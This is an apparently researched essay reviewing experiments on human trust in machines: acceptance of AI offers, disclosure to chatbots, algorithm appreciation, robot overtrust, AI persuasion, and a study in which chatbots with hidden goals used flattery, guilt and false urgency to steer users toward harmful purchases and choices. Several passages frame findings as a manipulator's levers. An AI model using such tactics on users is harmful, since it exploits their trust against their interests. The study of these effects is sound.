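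Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) applied this idea to shopping in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if an AI delivered it. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human. Garvey and colleagues think this is because people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offers, and so don't take a bad offer as a sign of selfishness. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the project began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" that leads them to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a person.

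The customer in this situation may be right that the AI isn't greedy, but is wrong to infer anything about the price from this, because the company sets the price and keeps the money. People who thought the robots felt pain, by contrast, were wrong about the machine itself. Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, as some rules require, wouldn't correct the customer's mistake and might even encourage it.

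Making a machine more humanlike might correct the impression that it has no intentions, but companies have little reason to do this when the news is bad. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* advises that a humanlike AI creates goodwill when the news is unexpectedly good, but arouses suspicion when it brings bad news, asks for sensitive information or faces the customer as an adversary. A company that followed this advice could use a chatbot with a name and a warm manner to announce refunds, and an impersonal chatbot to announce price rises.

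### Personal information

People may also tell a machine more because they don't expect it to gossip or misuse what it learns. *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) describes a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In the study, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one, and those who dealt with the machine were more likely to reveal their credit card details. People who believed more strongly in the rule were more willing to disclose to the machine but no more willing to disclose to the human, which suggests that they weren't just less careful in general.

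Part of this belief is about competence, since a machine might store card numbers more securely than a travel agent who writes them down. The part about motives is easier to exploit. Sundar told Penn State that even if machines have no ulterior motives, the people who develop and run them could prey on users' faith in them.

In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether people are also franker with a machine about their health. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that they recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. They told half that the interviewer was automated and the other half that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things and answered more openly. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit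 That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation that people had "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

People may confide in a machine because it seems unable to judge them or because it seems to have no motive to exploit them. These reasons are different. A patient may hide a drinking problem from a doctor out of embarrassment, without suspecting the doctor of any selfish motive. But the difference hardly matters to a manipulator, because someone who forgets that a company can read the conversation later will reveal the same things for either reason.

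But the effect doesn't seem to be general. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled studies that compared people's responses to machines and to humans who performed equally well. Across nine studies of self-disclosure, the average difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. An effect limited to embarrassing subjects could disappear in this average, so the result doesn't refute Lucas and colleagues, but it counts against the idea that people will tell a machine almost anything.

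### Bargaining against machines

Direct tests mostly find little difference between the splits people accept from a machine and those they accept from a person. In the 2013 study *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, responders accepted 53% of offers from a computer and 52% of offers from people. The gap was largest when an offer was fair to the responder but unfair to a third player, who had no say. The median responder accepted 67% of such offers from a computer and 52% from a person. Perhaps people are less inclined to reject an offer on someone else's behalf when there is nobody to be angry with.

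Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, also found that people generally didn't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants in Osaka divide 100 points with either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. Responders could reject an opening offer and make a counteroffer, but the delay reduced the value of both players' points. Responders accepted 86.0% of the AI's unfair opening offers (those below 50 points) and 85.3% of those from humans.

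This is a weak test of the blind spot, because the AI offered exactly 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening offers. The experiment can't show whether it would have got away with offering 20. It does show that some people resist even when resistance is expensive and pointless. After rejecting the first offer, a responder who made a counteroffer of c points could get at most

0.4 × (100 − c)

Even if c was 0 and the AI accepted, the responder would get only 40 points, the same as by accepting at once. Participants also knew that the AI's points wouldn't affect anyone's payment, so rejecting an offer punished nobody. They still rejected 18 of the 130 offers.

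In another group, people knew that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and acceptance of unfair offers rose to 97.6%. Those earnings came from the agent's game with a different participant, so accepting an unfair offer could benefit somebody else. Fu and colleagues think that people accepted more because a rejection could now hurt another human. However, the instructions didn't explain this, and some participants may have thought that they would personally profit from the AI's success. If the researchers are right, a machine can do better when people think someone depends on its earnings than when they think it has nothing at stake.

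Some people even treat machines more harshly than they treat humans. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, in which participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. They also cite *For What It's Worth* (Erlei and colleagues, 2022), which let responders choose whom to bargain with. Many preferred a human to an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money. People also don't seem to think that machines deserve more tolerance. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged it equally appropriate to reject a low offer whether it came from a language model or a human.

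In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured how much a machine loses from this treatment. In each of ten rounds, three players bargained over 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 players were human, and none knew their own label. Differences in bargaining skill or effort are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

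In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round on average, and players labelled human earned £0.879. The other players left those labelled AI out of somewhat more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. When players labelled human had one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap in earnings hardly changed over the ten rounds and was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself or for a person.

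Zhou and colleagues found that people behaved considerably less prosocially towards machines than towards humans, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and felt less moral concern for them. Yet in contests and negotiations, people were more satisfied with a machine opponent than with a human one. People's lower generosity towards machines and their greater forgiveness could have the same cause. If they think nobody is there, they have no reason to take a bad offer as an insult or to worry that a stingy reply will hurt someone. A machine that seems to want nothing may therefore be good at getting people to put up with a loss, but bad at getting them to be generous.

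The setting probably matters as well. In a bargaining game, everyone can see that an AI offering 40 points is keeping 60, so it's hard to think of the AI as disinterested. That may be easier with a chatbot that quotes a disappointing price, because the shopper doesn't see the company's profit margin.

### Robots that cheat

A machine's behavior can also make it seem to have a motive. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale had people play rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly with some people and cheated with others, either by claiming to have won rounds it had lost or by changing its gesture after seeing theirs. People engaged more with the cheating robot and attributed more mental states to it.

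Changing a gesture also involves extra movement, which alone can suggest a mind. To rule this out, Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues ran a similar game with 83 people for *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (2015). Their robot changed its gesture with everyone, but only sometimes to win. People were more likely to notice and protest when it cheated to win than when it cheated to lose or tie, and they rated it less fair and honest.

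If people start to see intentions in a machine once they catch it taking advantage of them, it may lose the benefit of seeming disinterested. But it's easy to catch a robot changing its hand from paper to scissors, while someone whose chatbot recommends the insurance policy with the highest commission may never find out. The two experiments also didn't test whether people who had caught the robot cheating became harder to influence.

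### Able but disinterested

A machine may be most useful to a manipulator when it seems very good at its job and seems to have no stake in the outcome. That would fit the ChatGPT experiment, where advice-taking rose with perceived intelligence and fell slightly with perceived capacity for experience. If so, a manipulator would do better to have the machine give recommendations or announce fixed prices than haggle, since haggling makes it seem to want something.

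It may be hard for a machine to seem both capable and free of intentions. Zhou and colleagues found that people attributed less agency to machines than to humans who performed equally well, and also rated the machines as less competent. However, the studies they pooled date from 2003 to 2024, and people who use current systems may be much more willing to believe that a machine is highly capable.

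None of these experiments directly tests the combination of seeming capable and seeming to have no motive, which would require varying each independently. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Shen and Jin, which Fu and colleagues summarise. People who imagined negotiating as consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm than a human, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. But Shen and Jin attribute the result to what people thought the algorithm knew, so it is unclear whether its apparent lack of a motive made any difference.

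## How does a machine's perceived capability change its influence?

Someone who thinks a machine is better informed than they are has good reason to move towards its answer. The more accurate they believe it is, the further they should move, so anyone who controls a machine with a reputation for accuracy can use it to move people further towards a false answer. In experiments, people generally take more advice from a machine that seems more competent, though they respond to competence much less than they should. In some settings, people rely on a machine less after seeing it make mistakes, but in others the mistakes make surprisingly little difference.

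### Weighting advice by its believed accuracy

Suppose a person estimates some quantity and a machine then gives its own estimate. Each estimate has a typical error, which statisticians measure by its standard deviation. Squaring the standard deviation gives the variance, and one divided by the variance is the precision. If the two errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the person does best on average by weighting each estimate by its precision. The machine's estimate then gets the weight

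w = (1 / machine variance) / (1 / machine variance + 1 / own variance)

and the person's final answer is

own estimate + w × (machine's estimate − own estimate)

This weight is the same quantity as the advice-taking score, so experimenters can compare how much weight people give advice with how much they should give it according to the formula. People can only go by how accurate they believe the machine is, which may be very different from its real accuracy.

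For example, a person estimates 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the machine says 150. The result depends on the standard deviation that the person attributes to the machine:

| Machine's believed standard deviation | Weight on its answer | Person's final answer | Standard deviation the person now expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 140 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 125 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 110 | 17.9 |

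Now suppose the right answer is 100 and the machine's operator chose 150 to mislead. A machine with a poor reputation moves the person's answer 10 points away from the truth, while one with an excellent reputation moves it 40 points. The lie also makes the person more confident. With the excellent reputation, their expected error falls from 20 to about 9 even though their answer was correct before the machine changed it, so they have less reason to check it.

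Improving a machine's reputation eventually adds little to its influence. If the person believed that the machine's standard deviation was 5 instead of 10, they would give its estimate a weight of 0.94 and answer 147, only 7 points higher. The person's own certainty matters just as much. Someone whose own standard deviation was 5 would give the machine with a standard deviation of 10 a weight of only 0.2 and move to 110.

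The formula assumes that the machine is honest, which is a serious omission here. If the machine had said 1,000, a person following the formula with a weight of 0.8 would answer 820, when anyone sensible would conclude that the machine was broken or lying. A simple correction is to let q be the probability, in the person's mind, that the operator picked the number for their own purposes, in which case it carries no information. The weight then falls to

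(1 − q) × w

so a person who thinks there is an even chance of this gives the most accurate machine in the table a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how much weight people give to advice when only its stated source changes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They were all then shown an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37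 against 0.21) and how much somebody would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

Participants' confidence that they were within ten pounds of the truth also rose more among those who thought the advice came from an algorithm (8.6 points out of 100) than among those who thought it came from people (4.5 points). The formula predicts this difference if participants believed that the algorithm was more accurate. In another of these experiments, participants rated their confidence in an algorithm's estimates at 3.76 out of 5 and in human estimates at 2.69.

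People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that their advice came from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people, and others that it came from one person picked at random from those 314. If everybody is equally accurate and makes independent errors, averaging 314 estimates divides the variance by 314, so participants should give the algorithm's advice a weight of 314/315, or almost 1, and one person's advice a weight of 0.5. They gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24.

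Even if people tend to misjudge photographs in the same direction, the average would still deserve nearly all the weight, because a participant's own guess would contain that shared error plus some noise. Some participants may not have known how much averaging helps, in which case they underestimated the algorithm but responded sensibly given what they believed. Either way, a very large difference in real accuracy produced a difference of only 0.10 in influence.

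Expertise reduced the influence of advice further. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 ordinary participants the same four tasks, which were to estimate a weight and make three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms. Experts have reason to rely less on advice, but the professionals discounted it too much, and their forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. Discounting the advice would have protected them if it had been deliberately false.

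### After people see the mistakes

A machine can quickly lose its reputation once people see its results. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business school students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and learned how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

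Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a task about airline passengers where the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. Among people who had seen the model win, the effect was clear in three of the four studies that tested it and fell short of statistical significance in the other.

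Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. People who saw their own mistakes, which were larger, didn't become significantly less confident in themselves. It was reasonable to think somewhat less of the model, since they had read that it was sophisticated and it missed by an average of 23 percentile points, but not to then bet on a worse forecaster.

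These results fit with those of Logg and colleagues better than the titles suggest. Participants in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it to a human or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. So people tend to start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lower it quickly when they see it fail.

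In these studies, though, people's choices depended on more than perceived capability. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, particularly after seeing the model's results. Some people may dislike giving up control of their bonus, or may expect a human to improve with practice while the model stays the same.

False advice is safest for a manipulator when people can't check it. Someone who asks a chatbot about tomorrow's weather will find out if it was wrong, but someone who asks which of two candidates to hire will never see how the other one would have done. A machine could build up a good record on easy questions before giving false advice on ones people can't check. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, participants saw true results only in the practice round, if at all, so they would have had little chance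 of noticing if the model had got worse once money was at stake.

### What makes a machine seem expert

In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) got people to prefer a machine's advice in one experiment and human advice in the next by changing only how they described the advisers. Participants answered questions such as how much purple there was in a mixture of purple and red, saw an adviser's answer, and answered again. The software generated every piece of advice by moving the participant's first answer up or down by between 6 and 9, so no adviser had real expertise.

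In the first experiment, the advisers were an AI with a name such as "Galaxy II" and another online worker. Both had supposedly scored higher than most earlier participants. Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second experiment, the advisers were an algorithm that supposedly combined several online workers' answers and a group of experienced experts. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the experts' 0.58.

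Participants' ratings of each adviser's expertise followed the same pattern, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in influence in both experiments. Hou and Jung argue that perceived expertise explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Studies that found people averse to algorithms usually compared the algorithm with a doctor or another expert, while those that found the opposite usually compared it with an ordinary participant. They also mention a series of experiments in which people mostly objected to machines making moral decisions, but preferred a medical computer system to a doctor when told that the system had a 95% success rate and the doctor 75%.

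The experiments have two weaknesses. Hou and Jung recruited 120 people for each but kept only 47 in one and 36 in the other. They most often excluded people because an answer had moved far beyond the advice or far away from it. They set this rule in advance because many people in a pilot had dragged the sliders at random, but it still selects participants by the behavior the experiment measures. They also changed the descriptions of the machine and the humans at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the reversal came from making the machine look worse and how much from making the humans look better.

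Not everybody responds to information about a machine's abilities. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, though a significant number did not. An average weight of 0.5 on a machine's advice could therefore mean that half the people accept the advice completely and half ignore it, which would be enough for a scammer who needs to persuade only some of them.

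People may think a machine competent to give one answer but not another. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes experts who evaluated possible investments with advice from an AI. When the AI recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect on them. They believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, and that an AI couldn't use it. The advice prompted them to look at the investment with tacit knowledge in mind, and they often disagreed with the AI. They didn't show this asymmetry with human advice. A machine's good reputation in one area may therefore be of little use to a manipulator in another, at least against experts.

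### When a machine seems to care

People apparently don't separate accuracy from motive, although the formula does. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023), participants talked to the same conversational AI after reading either that it had caring motives, that it had manipulative motives, or that it had no motives. Those who perceived a caring motive rated the AI as more trustworthy, more empathetic, and better-performing.

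So an operator might raise a machine's perceived capability without making any claim about its competence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it compares people by the motive they perceived, not simply by the statement they read, and some may have decided that the AI was caring because the conversation went well. People who rate a machine highly also may not take its advice. Chen and colleagues' companion video is evidence against the idea, since it produced less trust than their tool video.

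Seeming to care may help a chatbot when the user wants support but make it look less reliable when the user wants a fact. If so, a machine that seems to have no motive might be at a disadvantage in a personal conversation, even though the same impression can help it deliver a bad offer. But people talked to the system in only one of the two experiments, which could explain the difference in results just as well.

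### Robots that fail and still get obeyed

In some older experiments with robots, visible failure hardly reduced compliance. Paul Robinette and colleagues described the best-known one in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. The experimenters then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly minutes before. In exploratory follow-ups, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in.

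In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues found something similar in a home setting. Their robot behaved either correctly or erratically, then made odd requests, such as asking participants to throw away somebody's unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. Participants who met the erratic robot rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they complied. The nature of the request mattered more, including whether they could undo its effects.

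These results seem to contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants stopped using a model that outperformed them. This may be because people in a smoky, unfamiliar building are very unsure of their own judgment. In the formula, a person with a standard deviation of 80 gives a machine with a standard deviation of 40 a weight of 0.8, the same weight that a more confident person gave the best machine in the table. So an unreliable guide can strongly influence someone who feels lost. This explanation fits the dark room less well, since people already knew one way out, and it doesn't explain the orange juice at all.

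It's also doubtful that the participants were relying on the robot. They had volunteered for a study and could assume that the researchers wouldn't let them get hurt in a fire or destroy a stranger's important mail. If so, they trusted the researchers, and would respond differently to a burglar's robot. The robot in the fire may also have seemed to be in charge of the evacuation, which would give it authority as well as apparent competence. Salem and colleagues' experiment does show that people can do what a machine asks even when they have a low opinion of its abilities, so that opinion doesn't reliably protect them from the machine's influence.

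Apparent intelligence can also make people reluctant to act against a machine. In a 2007 study, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues varied how intelligent and how agreeable a robot seemed, then asked people to switch it off. People hesitated about three times as long when the robot seemed intelligent and agreeable as when it seemed neither. Both traits changed in that comparison, so we can't attribute the difference to intelligence alone, and hesitating is much weaker than refusing. But the result suggests that perceived capability could help a machine influence people even when nobody is asking for its advice.

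### Persuading people without a reputation

A machine's actual ability to persuade, which is separate from how capable it seems, has grown a great deal since those robot studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current language models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further these people's views moved than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

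The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers with experience of the charity raised it by 7 pence.

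Most of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

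People rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more humanlike, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. Seeming human did little to make up for having less to say. The limits on the AI also lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned, by nearly 12 points each. Each extra claim may persuade people a little, or a long list of facts may make the speaker look like an expert, whatever the facts are. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. If the second is right, a machine with no reputation can come to seem like an expert within a few minutes of conversation.

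Facts and arguments persuade rationally only if people can examine them, and here people largely failed to. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. An operator who doesn't care about the truth could use the same method, and people who would never accept a machine's unsupported claim might still accept its long list of false reasons.

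When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A small lasting shift from one conversation of about 14 minutes could still matter if people talk to the same system every day, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The experiments compared persuaders without varying their reputations, so they don't show how much more persuasive the AI would have been if people had thought it an exceptional expert.

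### Does influence rise, level off or reverse?

Influence appears to rise with perceived capability and then level off well before people accept everything the machine tells them. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues and by Hou and Jung, the average weight people gave to advice ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and even an algorithm that deserved almost full weight got about a third. This is weak evidence about the shape of the relationship, since each experiment compared only two advisers or descriptions at a time. A better test would describe the same language model at five or six levels of accuracy and measure how much of its advice people take at each level.

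The levelling off may partly come from people's attachment to answers they have already given. Two-thirds of Logg and colleagues' participants let an algorithm determine their bonus when they had to choose before making their own estimate. People who had already made an estimate usually moved less than halfway toward the algorithm's. The tasks and the descriptions of the algorithms also differed, so the order may not explain the whole difference. But it suggests that a machine would have more influence over people who ask it first, as many chatbot users do, than over people who ask it to check their work.

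None of these experiments shows people taking less advice because a machine seems too capable. People who rejected an algorithm had usually seen it make mistakes or were comparing it with a human expert, so it seemed less capable, at least relative to the alternative. Greater perceived capability could still reduce a machine's influence if it made people suspect the machine's motives. Suppose someone fully trusts the machine with a standard deviation of 20, and so gives its answer a weight of 0.5. They then hear that a new version has a standard deviation of 10 but is also clever enough to deceive them, and they put the chance of deception at one half. With full trust they would give the new version's answer a weight of 0.8, but their suspicion halves this to 0.4, so the better machine has less influence.

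This may become more common as people hear about AI systems that deceive or manipulate. It would give a manipulator a reason to make a machine look competent at its task but otherwise fairly simple, like a calculator or a satnav. The experiments on advice mostly used algorithms of this kind, which did one narrow job and gave people little reason to wonder whether they had another purpose.

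## How does the effect differ from one kind of task to another?

People tend to choose advisers to suit the task. They will happily ask a machine which of two parcels is heavier, but would rather ask a friend what to wear to a wedding. Yet they often follow a machine's advice on questions that seem unsuited to it, so a manipulative machine may influence them on matters of taste, feeling and morality as well as fact. Language models with a hidden goal have changed people's minds about quarrels with friends and public policy as well as money.

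### Heavy bottles and swimming caps

Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, tested the idea on 56 adults in Paris using iCub, a robot about a metre tall with the build of a four-year-old. A person controlled the robot behind the scenes (a "Wizard-of-Oz" study), but all the participants said afterwards that they had thought it was fully autonomous. The experimenter put each question to the participant, then to the robot, and then gave the participant a chance to change their answer.

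Twelve of the questions were functional, such as which of two sounds was higher or which of two bottles was heavier. The robot always contradicted the participant on the nine that were close calls. It agreed on the three obvious ones, because people in early trials had become suspicious of a robot that disagreed even when the answer was plain. The other three questions were social and had no right answer. Participants had to say whether a computer or a notebook matters more at school, a swimming cap or flip-flops at the pool, and a raincoat or an umbrella in the rain. The robot contradicted them every time.

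On average, participants switched to the robot's answer in 32% of the functional disagreements and 20% of the social ones. Nearly half of the participants never switched on a social question. Only three switched in at least half of their social disagreements, and all three followed the robot less often on functional questions, so they weren't just going along with everything.

Participants' comments suggest why they resisted. One pointed out that the robot had never been to a swimming pool, and several said it had never stood in the rain, or couldn't because of its electronics. The investment experts in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* doubted the AI's recommendations for much the same reason. On the functional questions, several people said they would rather rely on iCub's perception than their own, though a musician preferred to trust her own ear.

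However, the two sets of questions also differed in how certain people could be of their answers. Someone who has just lifted two nearly identical bottles knows they may be wrong about them, but someone who prefers an umbrella is sure of that preference. In the precision-weighting model, this greater certainty would reduce the robot's influence on the social questions regardless of what people thought of the robot. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have changed their minds about umbrellas for another person.

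Switching answers is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some participants kept their answer to a functional question even though they felt the robot was right, because they wanted to report what they had perceived themselves. One participant who did switch said that the robot was cute and she wanted to please it.

Gaudiello and colleagues suggest that people may have resisted because they didn't think iCub could make voluntary choices or social judgments, which would make low perceived agency the cause. But the researchers didn't measure perceived agency, and the remarks about pools and rain concern what the robot had lived through, not whether it can make decisions.

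The experiment also tested whether seeing the robot as a partner or a rival matters. Before meeting iCub, some participants imagined a future job in which they would team up with a robot for a prize, and others imagined competing with one. This made no detectable difference to how often they switched. But when later asked to rate the scenario from 1 (very competitive) to 7 (very collaborative), those who had imagined competing gave it an average of 3.57, so the exercise may have done little to make them see the robot as a rival.

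### Choosing an adviser and following one

To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the adviser, researchers need to vary both. In *Under Pressure*, Hertz and Wiese (2018) studied how far conformity to groups of computers and robots depends on how humanlike the group is and on the type of task. In their next experiment, *Good advice is beyond all price* (2019), participants chose a human, a robot or a computer to help with either a social or an analytical task. Some chose before they knew which task they would get, and others chose after.

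Participants who chose an adviser without knowing the task picked the human most often. Those who knew the task picked whichever adviser seemed to suit it. But how well the adviser suited the task generally didn't affect how often people followed its advice.

So people may be careful when choosing an adviser but not afterwards. If this also holds outside the laboratory, matching the adviser to the task offers little protection to people who don't choose a new adviser for each question. For example, someone might open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and then ask it about an argument with their sister, without reconsidering whom to ask.

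Consumer research also finds that people prefer different advisers for different tasks, and suggests that this preference is easy to influence. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that they trusted an algorithm more when the researchers made the same task seem more objective. *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (Longoni and Cian, 2022) found a similar pattern in product recommendations. People preferred an AI's recommendation when they cared about practical qualities, such as how warm a coat is, and a person's when they cared about pleasure. Longoni and Cian attribute this to a belief that AI is more competent than humans at judging practical qualities and less competent at judging pleasurable ones.

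A company that wants people to follow its machine can therefore make the task look more like a calculation, as a dating app does when it announces "94% compatibility". How the task looks may also explain why participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, even when predicting how much somebody would like a potential date. Although the question was about taste, it had a right answer that an algorithm might plausibly work out from data.

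Castelo and colleagues also increased reliance on algorithms for subjective tasks by making the algorithms seem more humanlike in their capacity for emotion. In the experiment on country populations, by contrast, people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took slightly less of its advice. The two results are compatible if people think that feelings help with questions of taste but interfere with questions of fact. If so, an operator could make a machine more persuasive by giving it an emotional manner when it recommends music and an unemotional one when it recommends a pension.

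### Moral advice

Chatbots can influence people even on moral questions, where resistance seems most likely because many people object to machines making moral decisions at all. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. An early version of ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and participants' judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read. This happened even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had affected them.

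People can object to a machine making moral decisions and still be influenced by one that gives moral advice. When a machine gives advice, people feel that the decision is still theirs, and they can judge its argument on its merits. Most people also feel torn about moral dilemmas, so even an adviser they don't think much of could sway them.

Responding to a good argument is rational, whoever or whatever produced it. But if arguments for opposite conclusions work about equally well, people's conclusions depend on which argument the machine gives them, and whoever controls the machine can choose the argument. The same is true of the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, where most questions were partly about values.

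### A shopping assistant with a hidden goal

Unlike the machines in these experiments, those in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) were given a reason to recommend things that were bad for the person. The study's 233 participants, roughly half of them Chinese speakers and half English speakers, considered either three purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and a place to buy clothes online) or three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

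Each scenario had four options, one that was best and three that were harmful in different ways. For example, one fitness tracker looked like an online scam, another was over budget and had more features than the user needed, and a third was cheap at first but required a subscription. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

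The chatbot was always GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular harmful option. It earned a notional 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

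Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift when a participant's top-rated option changed from the best one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. In the financial scenarios, this happened in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the strategy-equipped agent and 28.3% with the neutral agent. The figures were lower in the emotional scenarios, at 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Participants' choices also moved to the best option less often when the agent had a hidden goal. About 5% did so in the financial scenarios and 12% in the emotional ones, compared with about 30% in both domains with the neutral agent.

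This study comes closer than most to showing manipulation in the sense used here, because the agent had a covert aim that conflicted with the user's interests. But participants were role-playing users with problems they had been given. They spent no money and had no real quarrel to resolve, so they had less reason to think hard about the choice than someone facing it in real life.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions. Across all three agents, 49.4% of financial choices and 32.2% of emotional choices shifted harmfully. The trouble is that these totals include the neutral agent, which was also followed by many more harmful shifts in finance. A fairer comparison asks how much the hidden goal added. The standard measure for comparing two proportions is Cohen's h,

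h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

which allows for the fact that the same rise in percentage points is a bigger change near 0% or 100% than in the middle. For the manipulative agent against the neutral one, h is 0.68 in finance and 0.68 in emotional matters. By this measure, manipulation worked equally well in both.

The starting point differed, possibly because the emotional questions were easier. Before the conversation, participants in the three groups gave the best option an average of 6.9 to 7.4 in the emotional scenarios and 6.2 to 6.5 in the financial ones. Talking to a friend is clearly better than blaming oneself, but choosing between four unnamed fitness trackers takes some work. With only three scenarios per domain, a couple of difficult products could account for the whole gap.

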